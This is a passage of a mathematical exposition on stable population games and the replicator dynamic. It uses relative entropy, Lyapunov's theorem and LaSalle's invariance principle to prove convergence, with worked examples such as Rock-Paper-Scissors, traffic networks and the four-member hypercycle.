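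The reason is that A_ij + A_ji = v − 2c_m, where m is the smaller of i and j. The term in v drops out because the entries of z sum to zero. Writing each cost as c_1 plus the increases up to that point then gives

z'Az = −Σ (c_k − c_(k−1)) (z_k + ... + z_n)²,

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. No term is positive, whatever the value of the resource. If every longer wait costs strictly more, the game is strictly stable, since all the sums z_k + ... + z_n can be zero only if z is zero. If two neighbouring times cost the same, moving people from one to the other makes z'Az zero, and the game is stable but not strictly so.

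**Concave potential games.** In a potential game, the payoffs are the partial derivatives of a single function f, the potential. DF(x) is then the matrix of second derivatives of f, and the derivative test holds exactly when f is concave. Stable games extend this property to payoffs that don't come from a potential.

Traffic provides the main examples. Each driver chooses a route made up of several roads, and the payoff is minus the total delay. Let u_r(x) be the traffic on road r at state x and c_r the delay as a function of that traffic. Adding up the effects road by road gives

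(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) = −Σ (u_r(y) − u_r(x)) (c_r(u_r(y)) − c_r(u_r(x))).

If delays never fall as traffic grows, the two factors in each term never have opposite signs, so the game is stable. It need not be strictly stable, even if every delay strictly increases with traffic. Suppose drivers must cross two rivers, each with a north and a south bridge. If half use both north bridges and the other half use both south bridges, each bridge carries half the traffic. The same is true if half go north then south and the other half go south then north. These are different population states with identical payoffs.

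**Games close to concave potential games.** A game has a potential only if strategies affect one another symmetrically. In a road network, an extra driver on route i must hurt drivers on route j exactly as much as an extra driver on j hurts drivers on i. When there are three or more strategies, almost any small change in payoffs breaks this symmetry. Stability is more robust to such changes. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that transport researchers, beginning with Smith in 1979 and Dafermos in 1980, used it for networks where drivers on different routes affect each other unequally.

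Hofbauer and Sandholm's statement that games near a strictly concave potential game remain strictly stable needs a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose strategy 1 earns −(x_1 − ½)³ and strategy 2 always earns zero. The potential is strictly concave, but its second derivative is zero at x_1 = ½. For any ε > 0, adding ε(x_1 − ½) to the payoff of strategy 1 makes switches to it self-reinforcing near that state. It is enough to assume that z'DF(x)z is negative for every x and every nonzero z. Then z'DF(x)z is at most −k Σ z_i² for some k > 0, and the game remains strictly stable as long as the change in payoffs adds less than k Σ z_i² to z'DF(x)z.

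The difference between the two classes matters in current research. In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) study versions of the replicator dynamic in which strategies also respond to a filtered record of past payoffs. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the filter, solutions starting near an isolated interior equilibrium of a contractive game converge to it. They prove global convergence only for strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix, all of which are concave potential games.

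**Negative dominant diagonal games.** Suppose payoffs are defined for populations of any size, so that one can ask what happens when a strategy gains users and the others lose none. In these games, extra users of strategy i lower its own payoff, and this effect is at least as large as

½ Σ (|∂F_j/∂x_i| + |∂F_i/∂x_j|),

where the sum runs over all other strategies j. In other words, crowding within a strategy outweighs the average of the effects it has on the others and the effects they have on it. Since |z_i z_j| is at most ½(z_i² + z_j²), the diagonal terms of z'DF(x)z are large enough to offset all the others, and the game is stable. This condition is easy to check but far from necessary. Good Rock-Paper-Scissors doesn't satisfy it, because its diagonal entries are all zero.

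Adding the same amount to every strategy's payoff never affects stability or moves the equilibria, even if the amount depends on the state. Adding a fixed amount to a single strategy's payoff also never affects stability, because it does not change DF(x), but it can move the equilibrium. For example, a fixed fee for playing Rock shifts the equilibrium of good Rock-Paper-Scissors, but the game remains strictly stable, and relative entropy from the new equilibrium falls.

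### Potential games that are not concave

The coordination game, in which strategy 1 earns x_1 and strategy 2 earns 2x_2, is also a potential game. Its potential is f(x) = ½x_1² + x_2², which is convex. No equilibrium of this game is a GNSS, so relative entropy from any of them rises somewhere. Yet every solution converges, and the potential is the right function for proving it. Under the replicator dynamic,

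df/dt = Σ F_i(x) dx_i/dt = Σ x_i (F_i(x) − x'F(x))².

The rate of change of f equals the variance of payoffs across the population. This variance is positive unless all strategies in use earn the same, so f rises at every state that isn't a rest point. The calculation doesn't require concavity or a choice of equilibrium. For example, when a tenth of the population uses strategy 1, f is 0.815 and rises at a rate of 0.26. The relative entropy H from the corner where everyone uses strategy 2 falls at a rate of 0.17, while H from the other corner rises at a rate of 1.53. Choosing the right version of H would therefore require knowing in advance where the solution is going.

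When f is concave, both f and H serve as Lyapunov functions, and together they bound how fast f approaches its maximum. A concave function never lies above its tangent planes, so f(x*) − f(x) ≤ (x* − x)'F(x), where x* is a state at which f is largest. The right-hand side is the rate at which H falls, so this rate is at least the shortfall in potential, f(x*) − f(x). Since the shortfall never grows and H can't fall below zero, the shortfall after time t is at most the initial value of H divided by t.

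### Several populations

Many games involve distinct groups, such as buyers and sellers, each with its own strategies. The state then lists the shares within every population, and each population follows its own replicator equation. The matching form of relative entropy, which Avramopoulos uses, is the sum

H(x) = H_1(x_1) + ... + H_p(x_p),

where x_q is now the state of population q, and H_q is the relative entropy from that population's part of the equilibrium. Adding the derivatives gives dH/dt = −(x* − x)'F(x), as before. The definition of a stable game and the derivative test also carry over, with the entries of z summing to zero within each population.

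The individual terms need not fall. In Matching Pennies, members of one population earn 1 for matching their opponent's choice of heads or tails and −1 otherwise, and members of the other population earn the reverse. If 70% of the first population and 60% of the second choose heads, H_1 rises at a rate of 0.08 and H_2 falls at the same rate. More generally, every two-population zero-sum game is null stable, because the terms of z'DF(x)z come in pairs that cancel. Sandholm extends this to any number of populations if each pair of populations plays a separate zero-sum game.

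Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that a game between populations can't be strictly stable if the payoffs in each population depend only on what the other populations do. Any stable game of this kind with continuously differentiable payoffs is null stable.

Let z = (z_1, ..., z_p), with one part for each population. Each population's own behaviour has no effect on its payoffs, so z'DF(x)z contains only products of parts from two different populations. Keeping or reversing the sign of each part gives 2^p vectors. Each of these is also a possible change of state, so in a stable game the expression is zero or negative for each of them. Across all 2^p vectors, each product appears equally often with a plus and with a minus, so the values add up to zero. Since none of the values is positive, each must be zero. Hence z'DF(x)z = 0 for every x and z, and the game is null stable.

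Random matching between separate populations therefore never produces a strictly stable game, although matching within a single population can. A game with several populations can be strictly stable only if members of at least one population interact with each other. This is common in traffic, where commuters from one town delay each other as well as commuters from elsewhere. The theorem also limits a uniqueness result from 1965, in which J. B. Rosen proved that a game has only one equilibrium if it satisfies some mild conditions and a strict inequality of the same form as strict stability. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that a finite game between separate players who use mixed strategies can satisfy the weak form of this inequality only with equality, so Rosen's result does not apply to such games.

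In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) reached a similar conclusion for a different family of dynamics, in which players choose best responses with some random error. They showed that the mixed equilibria of a two-player game are asymptotically stable under every such dynamic if and only if the game is linearly equivalent to a zero-sum game.

The result of the derivative test can depend on the units of payoff. Multiplying the second population's payoffs in a zero-sum game by a constant c > 0 leaves the equilibria unchanged, but the game then fails the test unless c = 1. Dividing H_2 by c before adding it to H_1 gives a function that behaves just as H did in the original game.

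### A unique equilibrium is not enough

A strictly stable game has only one equilibrium, but uniqueness does not guarantee stability. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the centre is the only Nash equilibrium, and relative entropy from it rises at every other interior state.

Mismatching Pennies, which Jordan introduced in 1993, is an example with three populations. Members of population 1 earn 1 if they choose differently from their opponent in population 2 and nothing otherwise. Population 2 plays in the same way against population 3, and population 3 against population 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, half of each population chooses heads. If the share choosing heads in population q is ½ + d_q, then

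dH/dt = −2(d_1 d_2 + d_2 d_3 + d_3 d_1).

Relative entropy H falls when all three shares are above their equilibrium values, but it rises at a rate of 0.08 when they are 70%, 30% and 50%. Almost all solutions approach a six-sided cycle on the boundary of the state space.

With nonlinear payoffs, H can fall at some distances from equilibrium and rise at others. The three-strategy hypnodisk game has its only Nash equilibrium at the centre of the triangle. Inside a small circle around the centre, each strategy earns its own share x_i, so common strategies do better. Outside a larger circle, each strategy earns −x_i, so rare strategies do better. Between the circles, the payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other without creating another equilibrium. H falls outside the larger circle and rises inside the smaller one. An interior solution could converge only to the Nash equilibrium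 at the centre, where H is zero. Since H rises near the centre, no interior solution converges except the one that starts there.

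## From falling relative entropy to convergence: Lyapunov's method and LaSalle's principle

If x* is a GESS, relative entropy falls at every state where it is finite, except x* itself. This doesn't immediately imply that the population converges to x*, because a function can keep falling forever but level off above its minimum, or fall to its minimum while the state keeps moving.

H can level off above zero if the stakes shrink over time. An example is Rock-Paper-Scissors in which, at time t, a win is worth 3e^(−t) and a loss −2e^(−t). The equilibrium mixture still earns more than the average at every state except the centre, so H falls at every moment. The factor e^(−t) slows the motion without changing its path. Since its integral from zero to infinity is one, the population moves only as far in all future time as it would in one unit of time with fixed stakes. Starting from (0.6, 0.3,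 0.1), it approaches (0.233, 0.622, 0.145), where H is about 0.19.

In bad rock-paper-scissors, where a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the product x_R x_P x_S falls along every interior solution except the equilibrium at the centre. It tends to zero, its smallest possible value, yet the population keeps circulating near the edges of the triangle. This can happen because the product is zero everywhere on the boundary, so a small value doesn't determine which part of the boundary the population is near.

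A small value of H implies that the population is close to x*, and Lyapunov's theorem relies on this. If payoffs depend only on the population state, LaSalle's principle rules out H levelling off as the population approaches a state where H would still be falling.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Aleksandr Lyapunov published his theory of stability in 1892. Loría and Panteley, in *Stability, as Told by its Developers*, translate his description of what he called the second method, a group of procedures "independent of the search for solutions" of the equations. He modeled it on an argument from mechanics. Lagrange had stated that a mechanical system is stable where its potential energy is smallest, and Dirichlet proved this using conservation of energy. If the total energy at the start is less than the potential energy everywhere on the boundary of some region, the system cannot cross that boundary.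 Lyapunov extended the idea to functions other than energy and to differential equations in general.

A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that never rises along solutions. It is strict if it falls everywhere except at rest points. Lyapunov's theorem has two parts:

- Let L be continuous near a rest point x*, zero at x* and positive at every other state nearby. If L never rises along solutions, then x* is Lyapunov stable.
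- If, in addition, L has continuous derivatives and dL/dt is negative at every nearby state other than x*, then x* is asymptotically stable.

The proof of Lyapunov stability is Dirichlet's argument with L in place of energy. Choose a small neighbourhood O of x*, and let c be the smallest value of L on its boundary. Since the boundary is closed and bounded and doesn't contain x*, c is positive. A solution that starts inside O with L less than c would have to cross the boundary to leave, but L is at least c there and never rises along the solution. The solution therefore stays in O.

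H satisfies these conditions whenever x* is a GNSS, so every GNSS is Lyapunov stable under the replicator dynamic. In particular, every Nash equilibrium of a stable game is Lyapunov stable, even if the game has many.

For relative entropy one can also compute how far a solution may stray. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, bounds the total deviation from equilibrium:

Σ |x_i − x*_i| ≤ √(2H(x)).

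Positive and negative deviations balance, so no strategy can account for more than half of this total. Each strategy's share is therefore within √(H/2) of its equilibrium share. At the Rock-Paper-Scissors state (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), H is 0.00069 and Rock's share is 1.7 percentage points from one third. If w is at least l, no strategy's share will ever be more than 1.9 points from one third along the solution that starts at this state.

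### Limit sets and invariance

To prove convergence from distant states, one examines the limit set of a solution x(t). A state p belongs to this set if there are times t_1, t_2, ... going to infinity at which the states x(t_k) converge to p. LaSalle, in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (1966), takes this concept from G. D. Birkhoff.

For an interior solution of good Rock-Paper-Scissors, the limit set is the centre. In the standard game, it is the closed loop the solution follows. In the bad game, it is the whole boundary of the triangle, unless the solution rests at the centre. These sets are all invariant, meaning that a solution through any point of one stays in that set for all past and future time.

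LaSalle's principle concerns a solution that stays in a compact (closed and bounded) set K. Let L have continuous derivatives on K, with dL/dt ≤ 0 throughout K. Let E be the set of states in K where dL/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set in E. Then the distance from the solution to M tends to zero.

The proof first shows that L(x(t)) tends to some number c as t goes to infinity. This holds because L never increases along the solution and is bounded below, being continuous on a compact set.

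**L equals c on the whole limit set.** The limit set is not empty, because every sequence in a compact set has a convergent subsequence. If x(t_k) converges to p as t_k → ∞, then L(x(t_k)) converges to L(p) by continuity. But L(x(t_k)) also converges to c, so L(p) = c.

**The limit set is invariant.** Solutions that start close together remain close over any fixed length of time. Since x(t_k) converges to p, x(t_k + s) therefore converges to the state that the solution starting at p reaches after time s, so that state is also in the limit set. The same argument works for negative s, since t_k + s is positive once t_k is large enough.

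**The limit set lies in M.** The solution through p stays in the limit set, where L equals c, so L is constant along this solution and dL/dt = 0 at p. This holds for every p in the limit set, so the limit set is contained in E. Since the limit set is also invariant, it is contained in M.

Finally, the solution approaches its limit set. If it did not, it would be at least some fixed distance from the set at arbitrarily late times. By compactness, the states at those times would have a limit point at least that far from the set, which is impossible because the limit set contains every such point by definition.

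A mass on a spring with friction illustrates the role of invariance. Let u be its position and v its velocity, with du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u − bv for a constant b > 0. The energy ½(u² + v²) changes at the rate −bv², which is zero only when v = 0, as it is at both ends of every swing. So E is the line v = 0, which includes states where the spring is fully stretched. But a stretched spring pulls the mass back, so a solution through such a state leaves E at once. The only solution that stays in E is the one at rest, so M is the single point u = v = 0, and the mass comes to rest there.

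Sandholm's main convergence theorem for Lyapunov functions, Theorem 7.B.4, shows only that every limit point lies in E. Its proof is by contradiction. If dL/dt were negative at a limit point p, then L would drop below L(p) within one unit of time along the solution from p. The original solution passes arbitrarily close to p, so L would also drop below L(p) along that solution. This is impossible, because L decreases towards L(p) there. For the spring, the theorem shows only that the velocity tends to zero. The full principle follows by combining the theorem with the invariance of limit sets, which Sandholm states separately. The two versions give the same conclusion if E is invariant, for instance if it consists of rest points.

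Limit sets of solutions in a compact set are also connected, which can help prove that a solution approaching a set converges to a single point. In the earlier coordination game, the potential rises except at the three rest points, so every solution approaches the set of rest points. A connected limit set can contain only one of these three points, so each solution converges to one of them.

The principle has several discoverers. In 1952, Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii proved that an equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if a suitable function never increases along solutions and no solution except the equilibrium stays where the function's derivative is zero. Panasenko and Tonkov (2009), in *Extension of E. A. Barbashin's and N. N. Krasovskii's stability theorems*, credit them with the theorems on asymptotic and global stability for equations that don't depend explicitly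 on time. Krasovskii published a more general result in 1959. LaSalle's paper followed in 1960, and many authors now name the theorem after all three.

LaSalle made limit sets the centre of the theory. In *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, presented at a symposium in 1964, he argued that Lyapunov's original stability theorem and the theorem on limit sets together imply all the major results of this type, including those on instability. The function doesn't have to be positive or have its minimum at an equilibrium. LaSalle's version doesn't assume a compact set either, but without one a solution may go to infinity instead of approaching M.

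### A lower bound on every equilibrium strategy

The simplex is bounded, so the population state can't diverge to infinity. If H never rises, the state also stays away from the faces where H is infinite, and we can calculate a lower bound for the share of each strategy used in x*.

Let S = −Σ x*_j log x*_j be the Shannon entropy of x*. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of H gives

H(x) = −S − Σ x*_j log x_j.

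None of the terms −x*_j log x_j is negative, so none of them exceeds their sum, which is H(x) + S. If H starts at H_0 and never rises, then −x*_i log x_i ≤ H_0 + S at all later times, and hence

x_i ≥ exp(−(H_0 + S) / x*_i).

This holds for every strategy in use at x*, whether x* is in the interior or on a face.

In good Rock-Paper-Scissors starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), H_0 is 0.2405 and S is log 3, or 1.0986. Their sum divided by one third is 4.017, so no strategy ever falls below e^(−4.017), or 1.8% of the population. This bound equals the product of the starting shares, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. The product of the shares can't fall if H doesn't rise, and no share can be smaller than the product of all three.

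The other two shares add up to 1 − x_i, so their product is at most (1 − x_i)²/4. This raises the lower bound to about 8.6%. Scissors starts at 10%, so its share can fall by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

The bound is much weaker for strategies that are rare at equilibrium. Suppose x* uses two strategies with shares of 99% and 1%, and H starts at 0.1. The lower bound on the rare strategy's share is about 1.7 × 10^(−7). Any positive bound is enough for the proof, but in a real population of a million, a strategy with such a small share would have died out.

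The set K of states with H(x) ≤ H_0 is closed, since H is continuous where it is finite and grows without bound near the faces where it is infinite. Because the number of strategies is finite, K is also compact. A solution that starts in K stays there.

### The convergence theorem

If payoffs are Lipschitz continuous and x* is a GESS, then x* is globally asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic.

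If a solution starts with all the strategies of x* present, H_0 is finite. H never rises, so the solution stays in the compact set K. The derivative identity gives dH/dt = −(x* − x)'F(x), which is negative at every state in K except x*. Since dH/dt must be zero at every limit point, x* is the only limit point. The solution stays in a compact set, so it converges to x*. Lyapunov stability follows from Lyapunov's theorem, since H is zero only at x* and never rises.

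Sandholm states this as Theorem 7.2.4 for strictly stable games, in which the only Nash equilibrium is a GESS. The theorem also covers games with several populations, where the sum of their relative entropies replaces H. The proof uses only the GESS inequality, so it also applies to games that have a GESS but aren't stable.

The earlier game with payoff rows (0, 5, 1), (5, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) is one such game. Its equilibrium (½, ½, 0) is on the boundary, and H(x) = −½ log(4x_1 x_2). Every solution that starts with strategies 1 and 2 both present converges to this equilibrium, even if almost everyone starts on strategy 3. This is also true if no one starts on strategy 3, since H is finite on the edge where only strategies 1 and 2 are present. If strategy 2 is absent, however, H is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. A population that starts with a mixture of strategies 1 and 3 settles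 at half of each, although a newcomer using strategy 2 would earn 3 while everyone else earns ½.

This proof doesn't need the invariance of the limit set. Lyapunov stability doesn't involve limit sets, and convergence uses only the fact that dH/dt is zero at every limit point. For a GESS, x* is the only state where this holds. Invariance becomes necessary when dH/dt is also zero at other states, as it can be if x* is only a GNSS.

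For a GESS, one can prove convergence without using limit sets. Suppose H decreases to a limit c > 0. The solution then stays in the set of states with c ≤ H(x) ≤ H_0, which is compact and doesn't contain x*. The payoff advantage of x* is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a minimum r > 0 there. H would then fall by at least r per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So H tends to zero, and by Pinsker's inequality x tends to x*. The same argument shows that H takes at most time (H_0 − c)/r to fall from H_0 to c.

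### How fast the population converges

LaSalle's principle gives no rate of convergence. For Rock-Paper-Scissors, a rate follows from the earlier formula for the derivative of H. With d = w − l and |x − x*|² for the sum of the squared deviations from the centre, the formula is

dH/dt = −(d/2) |x − x*|².

Near the centre, the earlier approximation of H becomes (3/2)|x − x*|². Substituting this into the derivative gives

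dH/dt ≈ −(d/3) H.

H therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate d/3. The distance to the centre is proportional to the square root of H, so it shrinks at half that rate, d/6, which matches the real part of the eigenvalues in the linear approximation. With w = 3 and l = 2, H halves about every 2.1 units of time. One turn around the centre takes about 4.4 units, after which about 23% of H remains.

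Far from the centre, the fall in H is closer to linear. The squared distance |x − x*|² is at most 2/3, its value at the corners, so H can't fall by more than d/3 per unit of time. If Paper and Scissors each start with a share of one in a million, H is initially 8.1. With d = 1, it takes more than 23 units of time to reach 0.24, the value at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

The lower bound on the shares also yields an exponential rate for the whole journey. By Jensen's inequality,

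H(x) ≤ log Σ (x*_i)² / x_i = log(1 + Σ (x_i − x*_i)² / x_i) ≤ Σ (x_i − x*_i)² / x_i.

If no share ever drops below m, the last sum is at most |x − x*|²/m. Hence dH/dt ≤ −(dm/2)H, so H(t) ≤ H_0 e^(−dmt/2). This is an instance of a convergence theorem in Sandholm's book, by which a function that always falls at a rate at least proportional to its size tends to zero exponentially.

The result is conservative. From (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with d = 1 and m = 0.086, it guarantees that H falls to a hundredth of its starting value within about 107 units of time, whereas the rate near the centre suggests about 14.

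The same reasoning works for any game that has an interior equilibrium x* and satisfies, for some k > 0, z'DF(x)z ≤ −k|z|² for all states x and all z whose entries sum to zero. The payoff advantage of x* is then at least k|x − x*|², so dH/dt ≤ −kmH.

Strict stability alone doesn't guarantee an exponential rate. Suppose strategy 1 earns −x_1 and strategy 2 always earns zero. The game is strictly stable, and its only Nash equilibrium is the corner where everyone uses strategy 2. The share of strategy 1 follows

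dx_1/dt = −x_1²(1 − x_1),

so it eventually shrinks like 1/t. Starting from one half, it takes about 103 units of time to reach 1% and about 1,005 to reach 0.1%.

This game satisfies the inequality with k = ½. The exponential bound fails because the equilibrium is on the boundary and the two strategies earn the same there. Near the corner, H is approximately x_1, but it falls only at the rate x_1². But in the game with equilibrium (½, ½, 0), the unused strategy earns 1 at equilibrium while the others earn 2.5. Its share shrinks at a rate of about 1.5, and H falls exponentially.

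### Convergence to a set without stability

If M contains more than one state, LaSalle's principle shows only that the solution approaches M. The solution may keep moving along M without settling. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, one can apply the principle to the product x_R x_P x_S, whose derivative is zero at the centre and on the whole boundary. These states together form an invariant set. The principle shows that the limit sets lie in this set but doesn't imply convergence to a point, and the population never stops circulating.

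M also need not be Lyapunov stable. Sandholm gives an example similar to the earlier one of a point moving clockwise around a circle. This time, every point on the left half of the unit circle, including the top and bottom, is at rest. Let L be the height of a point. L falls along every solution on the right and is constant along every solution on the left, so every solution approaches the left half. But a solution that starts just to the right of the top travels down the entire right side before it approaches the bottom.

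Lyapunov's theorem doesn't apply here because L is not constant on the set of rest points. It is 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and it decreases along the solution from one to the other. LaSalle excludes this case by requiring L to be constant on the boundary of M. If M also lies inside a bounded region that no solution can leave because L is below a fixed level there, then M is stable as well as attracting. A single point always satisfies the requirement on L, so the problem can't arise in the convergence theorem for a GESS.

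### Payoffs that change over time

LaSalle's principle applies to equations that don't depend explicitly on time. LaSalle shows what can happen when they do by replacing the spring's constant friction b with 2 + e^t, which grows over time. One solution is u(t) = 1 + e^(−t). Its energy falls at every moment, and the mass slows down towards u = 1, where the spring is still stretched. The spring keeps pulling it back, but the friction becomes so strong that the mass hardly moves.

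The proof fails at the invariance step. A solution that passes close to p at a late time meets much stronger friction than one that passes close to p earlier, so its later path depends on the time as well as on p. The limit set is the single point u = 1, v = 0, which isn't a rest point of the equation at any time.

The invariance argument still works for some equations that vary over time. LaSalle proves that the mass comes to rest at u = 0 if the friction coefficient varies over time but stays between two positive constants. The energy argument first shows that the velocity tends to zero. Since the friction coefficient is bounded, the friction force also tends to zero, and the equation approaches that of a spring without friction. Limit sets of solutions are invariant for this limiting equation, and a mass on a frictionless spring can have zero velocity at all times only if it is at u =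 0. Balan (2018), in *An Extension of Barbashin-Krasovski-LaSalle Theorem to a Class of Nonautonomous Systems*, treats another case, in which the equation may vary over time except at states where the derivative of the Lyapunov function is zero.

The game with shrinking stakes also has a limiting equation, but it is dx/dt = 0. Every state is a rest point of that equation, so every set of states is invariant, and the principle doesn't exclude any of them.

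The principle is easier to apply when the equations change periodically with time. LaSalle proves a version for this case and credits R. K. Miller with a similar result for almost periodic equations. Suppose the difference w − l in Rock-Paper-Scissors rises from zero and falls back to zero during one half of each year and stays at zero during the other half. H is then constant for half of every year. But H is constant throughout the year only for the solution at the centre, so every interior solution converges to the centre.

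For other changes in payoffs, the direct argument for a GESS still works if the advantage of x* doesn't shrink to zero over time. Suppose the advantage is always at least W(x), where W is a continuous function that doesn't depend on time and is positive wherever H is finite, except at x*. If H levelled off above zero, W would stay above some positive constant along the solution, and H would eventually become negative, which is impossible. The population therefore converges to x*, however else the payoffs vary. With shrinking stakes no such W exists, because the advantage tends to zero at every state.

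## Games where relative entropy falls only weakly

Relative entropy H falls at every state except x* in a strictly stable game and never changes in a null stable game with an interior equilibrium. Many stable games are of neither kind. Every Nash equilibrium x* of such a game is a GNSS, so H never rises. But the equilibrium mixture may also earn exactly the average payoff at states other than x*, and H stops falling at those states, at least for a moment.

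To apply LaSalle's principle, one finds the set E of states where (x* − x)'F(x) = 0, and then the solutions that stay in E for all time. The states on those solutions make up the largest invariant set M in E. Every solution that starts with all the strategies of x* present approaches M.

When payoffs are linear and x* is in the interior, E is a flat slice of the simplex through x*. In that case H changes at the rate z'Az, where z = x − x*, and E consists of the points where this rate is zero. Suppose y'Ay = z'Az = 0 for two deviations y and z. The rate for y + cz is then c y'(A + A')z. In a stable game this can't be positive for any c of either sign, so y'(A + A')z = 0. The rate is therefore zero for every linear combination of y and z, so the deviations with zero rate form a linear subspace.

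The second step usually takes only differentiation. If E is the set where some function g is zero, then g and all its time derivatives are zero along any solution that remains in E. Setting each derivative to zero gives another equation that the state must satisfy.

### The four-member hypercycle

A hypercycle is a ring of self-replicating molecules in which each kind helps the next one to replicate. Manfred Eigen introduced the model in 1971 (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, *Hypercycle*, 2016). According to Sigmund's *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (1984), Eigen and Peter Schuster wanted a network in which several kinds of molecule could all survive, because when they replicate independently, all but the fastest disappear, along with the information they carry. They imagined a reactor with an outflow that keeps the total concentration constant, which turns the chemical equations into a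 replicator equation with the replication rate in place of the payoff.

In the simplest version, strategy i earns F_i(x) = x_(i−1), and strategy 1 earns the share of the last strategy in the ring. In *Dynamical systems under constant organization I*, Schuster, Sigmund and Wolff (1978) analysed this system for any number of strategies.

With four members, the payoffs are (x_4, x_1, x_2, x_3), and the centre x* = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium mixture earns a quarter of the sum of the payoffs, which is ¼ at every state. The average payoff is

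x'F(x) = x_1x_4 + x_2x_1 + x_3x_2 + x_4x_3 = (x_1 + x_3)(x_2 + x_4).

If s stands for x_1 + x_3, this is s(1 − s), which is at most ¼. Therefore

dH/dt = −(¼ − s(1 − s)) = −(s − ½)².

H never rises, but it is stationary at every state where strategies 1 and 3 together make up half the population. These states form a square that cuts the tetrahedron in two. Any state in the square has the form

x_1 = ¼ + a, x_3 = ¼ − a, x_2 = ¼ + b, x_4 = ¼ − b.

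To stay in the square, a solution must keep s at ½. The average payoff there is ¼, so the replicator equation gives

ds/dt = x_1(x_4 − ¼) + x_3(x_2 − ¼)
= −b(¼ + a) + b(¼ − a)
= −2ab.

A solution that stays in E must therefore have ab = 0 at all times. This leaves a cross made of two line segments, and one more derivative shows that no solution can move along it. The equation for x_1 gives da/dt = −b(¼ + a), which is −b/4 when ab = 0. The equation for x_2 gives db/dt = a(¼ + b), which is a/4. Hence

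d(ab)/dt = (a² − b²)/4.

Since ab stays at zero, this derivative is zero, so a² = b². Since ab = 0 as well, a = b = 0. So M contains only the centre, and every interior solution converges to it. The centre is also Lyapunov stable, because H never rises, so it is globally asymptotically stable.

For example, the solution that starts at (0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.25), where a = 0.1 and b = 0, leaves E even though s − ½ and its rate of change are both zero there. Strategy 2 is gaining users and strategy 4 is losing them, so b becomes positive and s begins to fall. After a short time t, H has decreased by about a⁴t⁵/80. The first four derivatives of H are zero at the starting state, and the fifth is negative.

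Sandholm sets the proof as an exercise, using the function −Σ log x_i, which equals 4H plus a constant. Bratus and colleagues also use LaSalle's principle here, but with the function [(x_1 + x_3) − (x_2 + x_4)]². They state that this function never increases, which can't be right because it is zero on E and positive elsewhere, so it increases whenever a solution leaves E. The function equals −4 dH/dt, and replacing it with H makes the argument work.

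### Slow convergence

Linearisation doesn't settle the four-member case. The eigenvalues at the centre are −¼ and ±i/4. The real eigenvalue describes the decay of s − ½, and the imaginary pair describes a rotation of a and b around the centre with a period of 8π (about 25) units of time. In the linear approximation, this rotation stays at a constant distance from the centre.

The nonlinear terms pull the solution inwards, but only weakly. To measure how weakly, let a and b be half of x_1 − x_3 and half of x_2 − x_4 at any state, and let u = s − ½. The replicator equation then gives exactly

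du/dt = −u/4 + u³ − 2ab.

As a and b rotate, their product changes sign four times per turn and keeps pushing u away from zero. If a² + b² = r² and r is small, solving the linear part of this equation shows that u² averages about 1.6r⁴ over a turn. H is close to 4r². Since dH/dt = −u², on average

dH/dt ≈ −H²/10,

so H eventually shrinks like 10/t. It takes about 9,000 units of time, or some 360 turns, to fall from 0.01 to 0.001, and ten times as long to fall to 0.0001.

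### Other numbers of members

With n members the equilibrium mixture earns 1/n at every state, so H falls at the rate 1/n minus the average payoff.

The three-member hypercycle is Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 for a win and l = 0 for a loss. Since w > l, the game is strictly stable. *A note on the replicator equation with explicit space and global regulation* (2010) reaches the same conclusion by substituting z_1 = −(z_2 + z_3), which turns z'Az into −(z_2² + z_2z_3 + z_3²). Near the centre, H falls to a tenth of its value in about seven units of time.

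With five or more members, relative entropy H is no longer a Lyapunov function. If the population is split evenly between two neighbouring strategies, the average payoff is ¼, which exceeds 1/n. H therefore rises at interior states close to this one, so the centre isn't a GNSS.

The centre isn't even locally stable. Its eigenvalues have real parts cos(2πk/n)/n for k = 1, ..., n − 1. The derivative test for stable games uses the eigenvalues of ½(A + A') on vectors whose entries sum to zero. These are cos(2πk/n), the same numbers without the factor 1/n.

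| Members | Values of cos(2πk/n) | Game | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5 | strictly stable | globally asymptotically stable |
| 4 | 0, −1, 0 | stable, but not strictly | globally asymptotically stable |
| 5 | 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | not stable | unstable |

For every n > 4, cos(2π/n) is positive and the centre is unstable. At n = 4 it is zero, which leaves linearisation inconclusive but is enough for the derivative test to show that H never rises. The four-member hypercycle is therefore the only one that needs LaSalle's principle.

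Even with five or more members, no strategy dies out. At any rest point on the boundary, at least one strategy in use earns nothing because its predecessor in the ring is absent. All strategies in use at a rest point earn the same, so the average payoff is zero. H therefore falls at a rate close to 1/n near every such rest point. Bratus and colleagues combine this with a general theorem to show that each strategy's share eventually stays above some positive level.

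When Sigmund wrote his survey, computer calculations indicated that solutions settle into a periodic orbit, but nobody had proved it. Josef Hofbauer, John Mallet-Paret and Hal Smith proved in *Stable periodic solutions for the hypercycle system* (1991) that a stable periodic orbit exists for a broad class of hypercycles. Under general conditions, the limit set of every solution is either an equilibrium or a periodic orbit, which rules out chaos.

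### Small changes in payoffs

A strictly stable game with linear payoffs stays strictly stable if payoffs change slightly, but when H falls only weakly, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can make H rise along some solutions.

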